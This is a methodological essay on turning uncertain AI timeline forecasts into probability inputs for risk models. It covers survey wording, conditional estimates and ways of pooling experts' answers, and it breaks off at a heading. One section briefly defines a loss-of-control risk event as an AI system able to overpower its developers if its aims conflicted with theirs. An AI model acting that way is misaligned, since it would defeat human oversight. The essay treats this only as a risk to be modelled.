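# Using uncertain AI timeline estimates as inputs to risk models

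## Timeline estimates as forecasts and as model inputs

An AI timeline estimate gives the probability that some advanced form of artificial intelligence will exist by each future date. Many estimates concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a system that can do nearly all the mental work that people do. Some concern machines that could take over every occupation, and others concern transformative AI, meaning AI that changes civilisation on a large scale. The estimates come from surveys of AI researchers, from forecasting websites, from mathematical models of computing power and research effort, and from individuals who combine all of these with their own judgement.

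Some people use timeline estimates to predict when an event will happen. Others use the estimated date and its uncertainty as one input for working out something else, such as how likely a catastrophe is or whether a safeguard will be ready in time. Both groups may use the same numbers, but the test of whether those numbers are good enough depends on the use.

### One estimate and the terms that describe it

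In his essay *Broad Timelines* (18 March 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord described Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate of when an AI system will arrive that is "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". Kokotajlo is a forecaster at the AI Futures Project whom many people associate with early dates.

The arrival date, T, is the date on which such a system first exists. T has one true value, or none if the system never arrives, but nobody knows it. A timeline distribution divides 100% probability among the possible dates and "never". The mode of Kokotajlo's distribution, its single most likely year, is 2028.

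Adding up the probability year by year gives the cumulative curve, F(t) = P(T ≤ t), which is the chance that the system exists by date t. The curve never falls, and it levels off below 100% if there is any chance that the system never arrives. Kokotajlo's curve reaches only 27% by the peak year and crosses 50% in 2030, the median date. It crosses 10% in 2027 and 90% some time after 2050, and these two dates bound the 80% interval. The remaining 20% is split evenly between earlier and later dates.

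Ord also cut the distribution up by US presidential term. Adding his figures together gives a few more points on the cumulative curve:

| Period | Chance that the system arrives in it | Chance that it has arrived by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Current term, to January 2029 | 28% | 28% |
| Next term, to January 2033 | 35% | 63% |
| The term after that, to January 2037 | 13% | 76% |
| Later | 24% | |

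Any probability Kokotajlo gives to "never" is included in the last 24%. In the table, the most likely year is 2028, which falls in the current term, but the most likely term is the next one. Less than three years of the current term remained when Ord wrote, while the next term has a full four years, which together hold more probability. The "most likely time" therefore depends on the length of the periods being compared, which is one reason to be wary of quoting it.

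These estimates are a snapshot from March 2026. Kokotajlo revises his views often and publishes estimates for several milestones. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), he gave a distribution dated 30 December 2025 and mentioned a 6% chance of no AGI even in 2050. That figure is inconsistent with the curve Ord described, which leaves at least 10% for the years after 2050. The two probably refer to different events, since the group uses "AGI" loosely for a range of milestones, so combining them would be a mistake. A few weeks after Ord's essay, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median for another milestone, the full automation of coding, had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028.

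### Forecast and model input

A forecast is a claim about when something will happen, and we judge it by what happens. If the expert-level system appears in 2031, a forecaster who gave a 35% chance of it appearing in the next presidential term did better than one who said 10% and worse than one who said 60%.

A model input is a quantity that a model uses, with its uncertainty, to compute something else. The model can be a computer simulation, a spreadsheet or a chain of reasoning on paper. Suppose a company is building a safeguard that it cannot finish before January 2029. It can use Kokotajlo's 28% for the current term, unchanged, as the chance that the safeguard comes too late. An assessment of the forecast in 2031 would not help the company, because it has to know today whether the distribution represents the uncertainty well enough for this decision.

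How accurate the distribution needs to be depends on the decision. If the company would speed up the work at any chance above 10%, it hardly matters whether the right figure is 20% or 28%, and even less whether the late tail runs to 2060 or 2160, so a crude distribution will do. For someone deciding whether to found a research field that will produce results in twenty years, the tail matters a great deal and the exact height of the peak in 2028 very little. The same distribution can therefore be a good input to one calculation and a poor input to another, whereas a forecast is compared with only one outcome.

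The distribution a timeline model produces can also be an input to a person's forecast, and that forecast can then be an input to someone else's risk model. Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland run a computer model of AI progress, and both weigh its results when making their own forecasts instead of adopting them outright. With Lifland's settings, the model gave a median of late 2030. He moved his own median to mid 2032, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data, which the model leaves out.

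Risk modellers cannot wait to see which AGI forecasters prove reliable before choosing whose numbers to use. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that AGI is a one-time event that has not occurred, so nobody has a track record of predicting it. Their report for the research organisation RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, was largely drafted by language models and checked by the human authors. They add that a good record on short-term, precisely worded questions may not carry over to a vague, long-term one. They compare the field to early climate projection and to pandemic modelling, where the stakes are also high and events are too rare to provide regular feedback. Even after AGI arrives, a single outcome will reveal little about which forecasts were sound, since an arrival in 2045, for example, would be improbable under Kokotajlo's distribution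 but would not refute it.

A timeline estimate used as a model input still has to be accurate. If the chance of arrival before January 2029 is really 3%, a company that plans on 28% will spend money it should have spent elsewhere, and careful modelling downstream will not correct the error. The standard for an input differs from the standard for a forecast, and is in one respect harder to meet, because someone has to argue that the input is adequate before the outcome is known.

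### Scenarios, assumptions and projections

Three other things can look like forecasts, because each of them may contain a date.

A scenario is a worked-out story of how events might unfold. Its author chooses it because it is plausible and instructive, and need not think it more likely than not. The best-known example in this field is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025. Lifland said in an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the group wrote it because they thought there were no good scenarios that played events all the way through. One of the co-authors explained in the online discussion of *Broad Timelines* that 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. His median had moved to 2028 before publication, but rewriting a nearly finished draft would have taken too much effort. The co-author saw no harm in keeping the earlier year,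 so long as the chosen year lies roughly between the 15th and 85th percentiles and the authors are open about it. That standard is reasonable for a scenario but far too loose for a forecast, yet many press reports treated the year as a prediction.

An assumption is a statement that an analyst takes as given. If an analyst assumes that AGI arrives in 2030, every result that follows is conditional on that date, and the calculation cannot test it. This is harmless as long as the results are presented as conditional. It becomes a problem when someone picks one date from a distribution and ignores the rest. Ord expects government ministers to do this with whichever credible date suits them, and compares them to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and plans for the 80% chance that it won't.

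A projection describes what would follow under stated conditions. Climate scientists, for example, calculate the warming that a given path of greenhouse gas emissions would produce, and the calculation can be sound even if the world doesn't take that path. Some AI timelines are projections in this sense. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, gives dates conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. Anyone using those dates in a risk model must first estimate how likely that is. If there is a fair chance that law, caution or lack of money will slow development, the unconditional distribution is later than the published one, perhaps by a lot.

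The five categories describe how an estimate is used, so the same number can belong to several of them. For example, 2030 is Kokotajlo's median, but it could also be the date in a scenario, a fixed assumption in a budget, or the result of a projection that assumes full-speed progress. A reader who sees "AGI by 2030" in a policy document has to find out which of these it is before using it in a calculation.

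### Why the median is a poor substitute for the distribution

The median is a reasonable choice for someone who must name one date, because the event is as likely to come before it as after it. The mean can't be used here because it has no finite value when there is any chance that the event never happens. The mode is easy to find on a graph, but in Kokotajlo's case there is a 73% chance that the event comes later than the mode.

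The difficulty is that timeline distributions are right-skewed, with a peak near the present and a long tail into the future. The early end of Kokotajlo's 80% interval is about three years before his median, and the late end is more than twenty years after it. Lifland's distribution of December 2025 was also skewed, with its 10th percentile in mid 2027, its median in mid 2032 and its 90th percentile in 2085. Ord puts his median for transformative AI at 2038, with an 80% interval that runs from 3 to 100 years away.

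The skew arises because the event cannot happen in the past, but there is no limit on how late it can happen. A shortage of chips, a missing idea or a ban can each delay progress by an amount that nobody can bound. One participant in the discussion of Ord's essay compared this to planning a project whose listed steps add up to four months. The sensible estimate is six months, because it allows for delays that one cannot list in advance. A scenario in which everything goes roughly to plan is therefore an early one, and the mode of a timeline distribution tends to come before the median for the same reason.

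The median would lose little information if the distribution were narrow and symmetrical. A second forecaster might also have a median of 2030 but be sure that the system will arrive between 2029 and 2031. If asked for a single date, this forecaster and Kokotajlo would give the same answer. But Kokotajlo gives a 28% chance of arrival before the end of the current presidential term and a 24% chance of arrival after January 2037, while the second forecaster gives no chance of either. Most of a risk analyst's questions would be about those two periods.

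If the company replaces Kokotajlo's distribution with its median, the safeguard due in January 2029 appears to be ready in time, but the full distribution gives a 28% chance that it comes too late. A research programme that produces results in January 2037 looks worthless judged by the median, because the event it was meant to prepare for would have happened years earlier. The full distribution gives a 24% chance that the results arrive in time, which may be enough to justify a cheap programme with a large benefit. The median's errors run in opposite directions, so no simple correction, such as shifting every date a few years earlier to be cautious, would fix both.

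A single-number estimate can also mislead in conversation. Ord thinks that almost anyone who hears "4 years" will understand something like three to five. He also suspects that much of the disagreement over short and long timelines comes from people describing different parts of the same probability distribution. People who worry about early arrival say that the world could change within a few years, while more conservative people reply that ten or twenty years is more likely. Both statements are true under Ord's own distribution. A cruder mistake is to compare one person's mode with another's median, or with the same person's later median. According to Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), several newspapers made this mistake with their figures.

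### How two institutions use timeline estimates without picking a date

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) lists five assumptions behind Google DeepMind's technical safety work. The third, the uncertain timelines assumption, is the modest claim that the timeline of AI development is uncertain, and so a broad range of dates is plausible, including short timelines. These dates are for the arrival of "Exceptional AGI", a system that matches at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. "Short timelines" means that it arrives before the end of this decade.

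The evidence Shah and colleagues cite consists mostly of forecasts that disagree. Ajeya Cotra published a model in 2020 with a median of 2052 for transformative AI, and two years later her median was 2040. A different method, which looks only at how often comparable technological efforts have succeeded, gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. In surveys of AI researchers, the year by which machines had a 50% chance of outdoing workers at every task went from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. Shah and colleagues also cite a study of 95 older predictions, which found that experts contradicted one another and that their predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. This disagreement would be very weak support for a particular forecast, but it is good support for the claim that nobody can rule out a wide range of dates, which is much harder to refute than any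 particular median.

From this assumption, the paper concludes that a developer needs an "anytime" approach to safety, made up of measures it can quickly add to current systems if needed. The paper therefore leaves out more basic research that might take many years to pay off. The case for an anytime approach is persuasive, since a small but real chance of arrival this decade justifies having something ready. Leaving out slower research is more of a choice. A broad range of plausible dates includes late ones, which would give that research time to mature, and the paper acknowledges that it could bring larger safety benefits. How to divide effort between the two depends on how likely early and late arrival are, which cannot be determined from a range of dates described only as "plausible".

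In a RAND report, Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend that planners treat forecasts as tools for structuring scenarios, "not point estimates to optimize around". They compare this to defence planning, where officials prepare for an attack because it is possible and would be grave, without waiting for agreement on its probability. Planners would then consider a forecast alongside their aims, options, constraints and tolerance for risk. They consider the general movement of estimates towards earlier dates a robust signal, but specific predicted dates a poor one.

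This approach is a sensible guard against false precision, and it may be all an official needs to decide whether a contingency plan should exist. Sarma and colleagues would have planners spend less time debating precise probabilities, but a risk model has to multiply by some probability. The risk from early arrival is ten times greater if the chance of early arrival is 50% rather than 5%, and both figures would count as plausible.

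## Choosing the event and conditions the estimate refers to

Before multiplying by the probability of early arrival, a risk modeler has to define the event that is arriving. It is sensible to identify the event that triggers the risk first, and then look for an estimate of when that event will happen. Many people instead start from a well-known figure, usually a date for AGI, and assume that the risk they care about begins on that date, although it may begin years earlier or decades later.

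### Matching the event to the risk

Sarma and colleagues divide the arrival of an AI capability into three stages. Capability existence begins when a system first has the capability, probably inside the company that built it. Operational deployment begins when widely used products or workflows include the capability. Societal transformation begins when the capability has measurable, large-scale effects on productivity, jobs, national security or geopolitics. Computer scientists mostly forecast capabilities, while economists mostly forecast economic effects, so a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

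In a model of the damage from AI-assisted cybercrime, the event might be the first time that a small group without specialist skills can use an AI system to break into well-defended networks. Such a system needn't be able to run a company or do original physics, so it could arrive long before AGI. The relevant date falls somewhere between the first two stages, because attackers can't use a system that exists only inside the developer's network, but they need only one stolen copy, not wide deployment. If attackers already have such a system, the arrival date is no longer uncertain, and the model needs the frequency and cost of attacks instead, along with some measure of how much the same tools help defenders.

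Estimates exist for narrow capabilities like this. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that the research group AI Impacts ran in October 2023. One of its 39 tasks was to find and patch a security flaw in a popular open-source project without human help, and finding a flaw is also the first step in exploiting one. The combined forecast gave this task at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years, much sooner than the forecast for AI that outperforms people at everything. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build the system in less than a year if it chose to, so this date can come even before the capability exists.

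For a model of loss of control, the relevant event is instead the existence of a system that could overpower its developers if its aims conflicted with theirs. Public release does not matter here because the danger starts inside the company. An economic definition of AGI may be a poor substitute because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, a system might meet it by doing a wide range of mental work without independently pursuing goals, the behavior that causes the concern.

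Ord's estimate for transformative AI is closer. He loosely defines this as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned (had aims at odds with ours) and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. This is a higher bar than the risk model requires, since a system might be able to overpower one company but not everyone else. The estimate still provides a useful bound, because any system that meets Ord's definition could also overpower its developers. The probability of the developers' event by any given date must therefore be at least as high as his probability for transformative AI. Someone who accepts his median of 2038 should have a median for the developers' event of 2038 or earlier.

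Earlier in the same essay, Ord gives three examples of the threshold, joined by "or": AI could take over, it has made half of people permanently unemployable, or it has doubled the rate of technological progress. A definition joined by "or" is met as soon as any one of its conditions is met, rather than when all of them are, as "and" would require.

Mass unemployment would come late in the sequence, because machines that can do a job don't replace workers until employers start using them. That delay could be long. Sarma and colleagues cite research on the electrification of American factories, where productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. The delay could also be short, since software spreads quickly (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months) and a capable enough system might speed up its own deployment. A model of unemployment therefore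 has to add an uncertain delay to the date when the capability arrives. Sarma and colleagues suggest that labour policy can respond to economic effects as they appear, whereas security measures should follow the capability itself.

The survey's date for full automation of labour (FAOL) may be too early or too late for a model of mass unemployment. FAOL is the point at which machines could do every job, which may come long before employers actually replace people. But mass unemployment could also arrive before FAOL, since losing a third of jobs would be enough. There is no reason to expect these two errors to cancel.

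### Two similar definitions, 69 years apart

The same survey shows how large an error choosing the wrong event can cause. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when to expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human ...". They asked others about full automation of labor (FAOL), defined as when, for any occupation, machines could be built that do it better and more cheaply than people. They told both groups to ignore jobs where being human is an inherent advantage, such as jury service, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

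The 2023 answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 50% chance of FAOL by 2116. One would expect the two dates to be close together, because an occupation is either a complex task or a bundle of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The gap has appeared in every round of the survey, including the latest, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, gives the dates from that round.

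| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of FAOL by | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Suppose a model needs the chance that the event happens by 2047. The 2023 HLMI answers give 50%. The FAOL answers give between 10% and 20%, because the FAOL curve crosses 10% in 2037 and, according to AI Impacts' reanalysis *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, does not reach 20% until 2051. If everything else in the model stays the same, the choice between these two nearly identical definitions changes the calculated risk by a factor of 2.5 to 5.

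The gap is much smaller at the early end, where the 10% dates are 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL. It is very large at the late end, and the same reanalysis puts the 80% date for FAOL at 2843. That year is not a credible estimate, because half of the respondents gave probabilities only for fixed dates up to 50 years ahead, and their curves are extrapolated beyond that. Even the 2116 median depends partly on this extrapolation.

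Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what accounts for the gap. The survey assigned the two questions at random, so the gap can't come from asking them of different kinds of people. The paper offers several conjectures, and its earlier preprint (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) lists more.

The gap between the HLMI and FAOL estimates might come from a difference in conditions. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so those who answered about FAOL may have allowed for a war or a collapse. This could explain the whole gap only if respondents were extremely pessimistic. To lower a 50% chance by 2047 to 20%, they would have to give at least a 60% chance to a disruption that rules out full automation by that date.

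The order of the questions may also have pushed the FAOL estimates later by making respondents think about hard cases first. Before giving a date for FAOL, they estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated.

Another possibility is that people imagine physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". The occupations that respondents named as likely to be among the last to be automated count slightly against this. The largest group of answers Grace and colleagues received, 91, fell under computer and mathematical work, followed by 77 in the sciences. If respondents saw robotics as the main obstacle, one would expect them to have named more manual jobs, such as plumbing.

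Finally, respondents may have thought about adoption, although they were told not to. Even Sarma and colleagues make this mistake in the summary of their report, which describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Elsewhere they give the survey's HLMI figure a definition from an older survey, under which machines need only do most professions as well as a typical person. A modeller who took the survey's dates from that report would have the correct years but would misunderstand which events they refer to.

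These explanations are all conjectures. Portfolio reports that after the 2024 round, the researchers still found the size of the gap unclear and thought that differences in definition and wording might explain part of it. An experiment could distinguish between the explanations fairly cheaply, for example by adding the no-disruption instruction to the FAOL question for half the respondents, or by dropping the questions about particular occupations.

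Without such an experiment, a modeller can't tell which of the two dates better represents what AI researchers believe. The AI Impacts reanalysis merges the two sets of answers, which gives a median of 2073. Merging is reasonable for anyone who thinks that both questions describe one event and that the wording only adds noise. But if respondents had two different events in mind, 2073 isn't an estimate of when either will happen. It is safer to run the risk model with each curve separately and see whether the preferred action changes.

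### Conditions attached to an estimate

The no-disruption instruction makes the HLMI date a conditional estimate, and press reports usually drop the condition. The AI Futures Project's condition of full-speed development is stronger. A law that slowed AI companies would break it, but might not count as a "major negative disruption" to science. Two forecasters could therefore give the same median under these two conditions and still disagree about when the event will actually happen. Some conditions are less visible. Sarma and colleagues largely assume that investment and progress will continue on their present course, and they mention the possibility of a long stagnation but don't develop it.

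To remove a condition, the modeller needs the chance that it holds and an estimate for the case where it doesn't. Write C for the condition. Then

P(T ≤ t) = P(C) × P(T ≤ t | C) + P(not C) × P(T ≤ t | not C).

In an invented example, a forecast gives a 50% chance of reaching an AI milestone by 2030 if development proceeds at full speed. There is a 70% chance that it does, and slower development would have a 10% chance of reaching the milestone by then. The overall chance is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 38%. People often calculate only the first product, 35%, which assumes that slower development has no chance of reaching the milestone by 2030. The error is small here but would be larger for later dates, when even slower development has a good chance of reaching the milestone.

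Sometimes a risk model should keep estimates for different conditions separate. A government that wants to know what a slowdown would achieve needs one curve for full speed and another for the slowdown, because an average of the two wouldn't show the difference. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking more forecasting questions in this conditional form, because a decision-maker can learn little from an overall probability about whether a particular action would change it.

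An estimate can also be conditional on the event happening. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports new figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of AI experts. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, meaning AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. If that happens, the median date is 2050. Because this date excludes the chance that most panellists don't agree by 2100, the figures imply that the unconditional median is later.

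For a person who holds both views, the chance that the event happens by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. This person's overall median is the year when the conditional curve reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 50%. The two published figures do not determine that year. If the conditional curve rose in a straight line from 50% in 2050 to 100% in 2100, the median would be mid-2062. Timeline curves usually rise more steeply at first and then flatten, which would make it somewhat earlier. The remaining 20% covers both arrival after 2100 and no arrival at all, and a model that runs beyond 2100 would have to divide it between them.

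This calculation works for one person but not for a panel, because the median of a product is generally not the product of the medians. Three imaginary panellists are enough to show this:

| Panellist | AGI by 2100 | AGI by 2050, if by 2100 | AGI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| B | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| C | 95% | 90% | 85.5% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 30% |

The first two medians match the Institute's and multiply to 40%, but the median panellist gives only a 30% chance of AGI by 2050. With other answers, that median could just as well be above 40%. Someone with the individual answers should multiply each person's answers together before combining the results across the panel. Someone with only the published medians can use 40% as the view of a hypothetical person, but should not call it the panel's view.

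### Whether AGI has an arrival date

All of this assumes that the event has a date, and some critics deny that AGI does. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues formally that a system is general only relative to a specified set of tasks, how often each task comes up, a measure of success and a resource budget. Without these, the claim that a system is AGI is undefined, so it is neither true nor false. He also argues that a very small change in the mix of tasks can make a system lose its generality. In his view, using "human-level" as the standard doesn't solve the problem, because people differ widely and are good mainly at the tasks their surroundings have trained them for.

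This problem seems to arise in practice. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers, in which 22.3% said that AGI already exists and 3.9% said that it can never be built. The poll is small, but its respondents disagreed about whether AGI had already arrived even though they had a common definition, roughly a system that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks.

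Ord accepts that AGI is a vague concept but denies that this makes it useless. He compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers who climb into it can't say at which step they entered, but they were still sensible to plan for poor visibility and bring ropes. He adds that the concept is most useful from a distance and much less useful at the edge, where he thinks we may already be.

How good this reply is depends on the time span being estimated. If people could reasonably disagree by three years about when AGI arrived, that hardly matters to a distribution whose 80% interval covers more than twenty years, but it matters a great deal to someone who needs the probability of arrival before January 2029. Ord's concession is therefore more damaging for short-term risk models, which are the ones most in demand, than for long-term ones.

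Sarma and colleagues reply differently, treating AGI as a family of related concepts with different implications for policy. They recommend that planners say which concept they mean and which of the three stages it has to reach. They note that in exercises held in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with their definition of AGI and the lead time they thought they had. Their approach means giving up the single date but keeping the forecasts. It also greatly weakens Majumdar's objection, at least for risk models, because a modeller only has to decide whether a system can do the particular things that make the harm possible, not whether it is truly general. Specifying tasks and resources is also what Majumdar asks for.

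Precise criteria have drawbacks too. Sarma and colleagues observe that forecasting websites need criteria that someone can check, which makes the target narrower and easier to reach, and so probably makes their dates earlier than those in surveys with broader definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids narrow criteria by defining the event as an agreement among its panellists, which can be dated but might come well after the capability. This delay matters little in a model of unemployment, but in a model of loss of control, the dangerous period could begin and end before the panel votes.

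Several capability dates work better than one when the risk grows in steps, or when useful action is possible between steps. A model of loss of control might use one date for AI that does most AI research and another for AI that could overpower its developers. The first is easier to observe and would be a warning of the second. Sarma and colleagues propose such observable triggers, including AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own or automating more than half of AI research. Several dates also help because AI abilities are uneven, and a system may be dangerous at hacking for years before it can manage a long project.

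Each extra date needs its own estimate, and the modeller also has to specify how the dates depend on one another, because if AI takes over research early, the later milestones will probably come early too. One date is enough when a single threshold accounts for nearly all of the risk, or when the milestones are likely to follow each other so closely that nobody could act between them.

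## Turning experts' dates into a probability distribution

After choosing an event, a modeller needs the cumulative curve for it. The best-known curves come from the surveys of AI researchers that AI Impacts has run since 2016. Each respondent gave three numbers, and the survey team later built the curves from them. A modeller who uses a finished curve accepts all the choices the team made in building it, some of which hardly affect the result while others move it by a decade or more.

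### From three answers to a curve

For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year, and offered $50 for taking part. To keep the survey short, they gave each respondent a random selection of the questions, so 1,714 answered about HLMI and 774 about FAOL.

Each of these people supplied three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of them saw fixed probabilities, and wrote down how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half saw fixed years, and wrote down the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. (Most other questions used 50 years instead of 40. The difference was a slip in an earlier round, which the researchers kept so that the rounds would stay comparable.)

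Three points do not make a curve, so Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers. This is a standard right-skewed distribution for waiting times, with the density

f(t) = t^(k−1) e^(−t/θ) / (Γ(k) θ^k),

where t is the number of years from now. The shape k controls how lopsided the curve is, the scale θ stretches it along the time axis, and the bottom line makes the total come to 100%. For each person, a computer looks for the k and θ that minimise the sum of the squared differences between the curve and the three probabilities. Grace and colleagues then averaged the heights of all the fitted cumulative curves at each date:

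F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n.

A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't match all three answers exactly. For example, a hypothetical expert A gives a 10% chance of HLMI within 3 years, 50% within 6 and 90% within 20. The best-fitting gamma curve comes close to the first two answers but puts the chance by year 20 above 99.8%, which removes nearly all of the 10% chance that A left for later dates. A second hypothetical expert, B, gives the same three probabilities for 10, 40 and 100 years, and a gamma curve matches these to within about one percentage point.

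Real respondents had the same trouble as A. Tom Adamczewski, who reanalysed the 2023 data for AI Impacts, describes one who gave a 90% chance by year 150 and whose fitted curve gives 99.98%. He blames the use of squared differences, which treats this as an error of ten percentage points even though the odds have gone from 9 to 1 to several thousand to 1. He tried a measure of fit that penalises such errors more heavily, and then a more flexible family of curves that passes through all three points. Neither made much difference to the pooled curve. He says he doesn't fully understand why, but it may be because most of the individual fits were acceptable. The gamma curve is therefore a serious problem only for someone who wants to use a single expert's curve rather than the pooled result.

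### What "the experts' median date" means

In the 2023 survey, the averaged curve for HLMI crosses 50% in 2047. Reports of the survey often say that experts expect HLMI by then, but a typical expert might not give a date close to 2047.

Experts A and B show how this can happen. If we join each expert's answers with straight lines and average the two curves, the average crosses 50% about 17 years from now. A thinks there is an 81% chance that HLMI will exist by then, and B thinks 19%. The 17-year "experts' median date" matches neither A's own median of 6 years nor B's of 40.

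The real respondents disagreed nearly as much. Among those given fixed probabilities, the middle 70% of answers for when the chance would reach 50% ranged from 7 to 50 years. Adamczewski also combined the HLMI and FAOL answers and found that a quarter of individuals gave less than a 1% chance by 2048 and another quarter gave more than 60%.

The published graph can hide this disagreement because the band around its central curve is a confidence interval for the average. The band is thin because the sample is large, and it would stay thin however much the respondents disagreed. Grace and colleagues warn that it narrowed between 2022 and 2023 because more people took part, not because respondents' predictions converged.

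### The wording of the question

The researchers randomly assigned half of the HLMI sample to see fixed years and the other half to see fixed probabilities. The averaged curve reached 50% after 34 years for the fixed-years group and after 17 years for the fixed-probabilities group, although random assignment should have made their answers similar. The published date of 2047 comes from giving the two groups equal weight.

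This 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys that attracted so much attention. The same gap appeared in earlier rounds and in a separate 2019 survey, so it is not an accident of one sample. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), which reports the 2019 survey, found that respondents gave timelines 57% shorter when they were shown fixed probabilities.

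Nobody knows which wording produces more accurate answers. One guess is that people who see the figures 10, 20 and 40 take them as a hint about the sensible range and spread their probabilities across it. A larger sample would not remove an error caused by the wording, because averaging only removes errors that differ from person to person, and this one affects everybody who reads the same question.

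As with the HLMI and FAOL dates, a modeller should run the calculation with each curve separately. The difference is large even in the raw answers. The median respondent gave HLMI a 30% chance within 20 years when asked about fixed years, but put the 50% date at 20 years when asked about fixed probabilities. If the two curves favour different actions, the decision depends on how the survey asked the question, and the modeller should tell the decision-maker so.

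### Pooling people who disagree

Averaging probabilities at each date is only one way to pool. Another is to average the dates at each probability. For A and B the two methods give very different curves:

| Chance of HLMI | A | B | Averaging their years | Averaging their probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 years | 10 years | 6.5 years | about 3.5 years |
| 50% | 6 years | 40 years | 23 years | about 17 years |
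| 90% | 20 years | 100 years | 60 years | 85 to 100 years |

Averaging the experts' years gives a 10% chance of HLMI within 6.5 years. But A gives more than 50% by then, so the average of their probabilities would be at least 25% even if B gave 0%. Interpolating linearly between each expert's answers puts that average at 29%. In a model of early risk, the choice of method changes the result by a factor of nearly three.

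The right method depends on why A and B disagree. Suppose that A thinks current methods are enough to reach HLMI and B thinks that a fundamental discovery is still missing. One of them is right about this and the other is wrong. If the modeller can't tell which and gives each view a weight of one half, the rules of probability lead directly to

P(T ≤ t) = ½ F_A(t) + ½ F_B(t),

which is the average of the probabilities. The average of the years describes a world with half a missing discovery, in which neither of them believes.

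Suppose instead that A and B accept the same model and differ only because each has made a rough estimate of the same quantity, such as the growth rate of computing power. Averaging the years then makes sense, because their errors will partly cancel and a curve between the two is a better guess than either.

Disagreement about AI seems to come largely from different views of how it will develop, rather than from rough estimates of the same quantity. In the Cybernews poll that Playtech reported, 52.4% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% said current methods are enough, and 26.2% said they might be. Adamczewski found a similar division in the AI Impacts data, where the FAOL probabilities for 2080 and 2100 formed two clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%. Rough estimates of a single quantity would more likely form one cluster with a peak in the middle. The HLMI answers were less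 divided, so the case for averaging probabilities is somewhat weaker there.

Averaging probabilities also has a drawback, because a few experts who are confident in early dates can greatly raise the early part of the curve. If they are overconfident, the model will overstate the early risk. This is a reason to consider medians, which don't depend on how extreme the most extreme answers are.

Adamczewski takes the median probability at each date. This gives a narrower distribution than the mean does, with later dates at the early end of the curve and earlier dates at the late end. He chose it mainly for convenience, because the median of the probabilities and the median of the years give the same curve. His confidence that it improves on the mean is "very low", although he thinks the choice has a high impact on the numbers. If an action is worthwhile in a risk model that uses the mean but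 not in one that uses the median, the case for it depends on the views of a minority, whose reasons are worth examining.

Zhang and colleagues fitted a gamma curve to each of their 289 respondents' forecasts, then drew one curve from the median shape and the median scale. They preferred this to averaging probabilities because earlier research had found it more accurate and because outliers affect it less. With their data, both methods put the 50% date for human-level machine intelligence at about 2060, but the median method gave a steeper curve. Comparing only the 50% dates would miss the difference in the early and late probabilities, which matter more to a risk model.

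Their method can also go badly wrong when people differ as much as A and B do. The median of two numbers is their average, and averaging A's and B's shapes and scales gives a curve with a 10% date about 17 years away and a 50% date a little over 40 years away. Each is later than the corresponding date on either expert's curve. This happens because the combined curve gets part of its shape from A's compact curve and most of its scale from B's stretched one. Such a result is less likely with hundreds of respondents, but still possible.

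Some statisticians recommend averaging odds instead, by multiplying the n forecasters' odds together and taking the nth root. Very confident forecasts affect this average more than they affect the ordinary one. If one person says 10% and another says 1%, the result is 3.2%. If the second person says 0.1% instead, the result falls to 1.0%, whereas the ordinary average falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%. The method is of little use for the AI Impacts data, because many respondents answered 0% or 100%, and a single 0% can make the pooled probability zero.

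### Medians and means of dates

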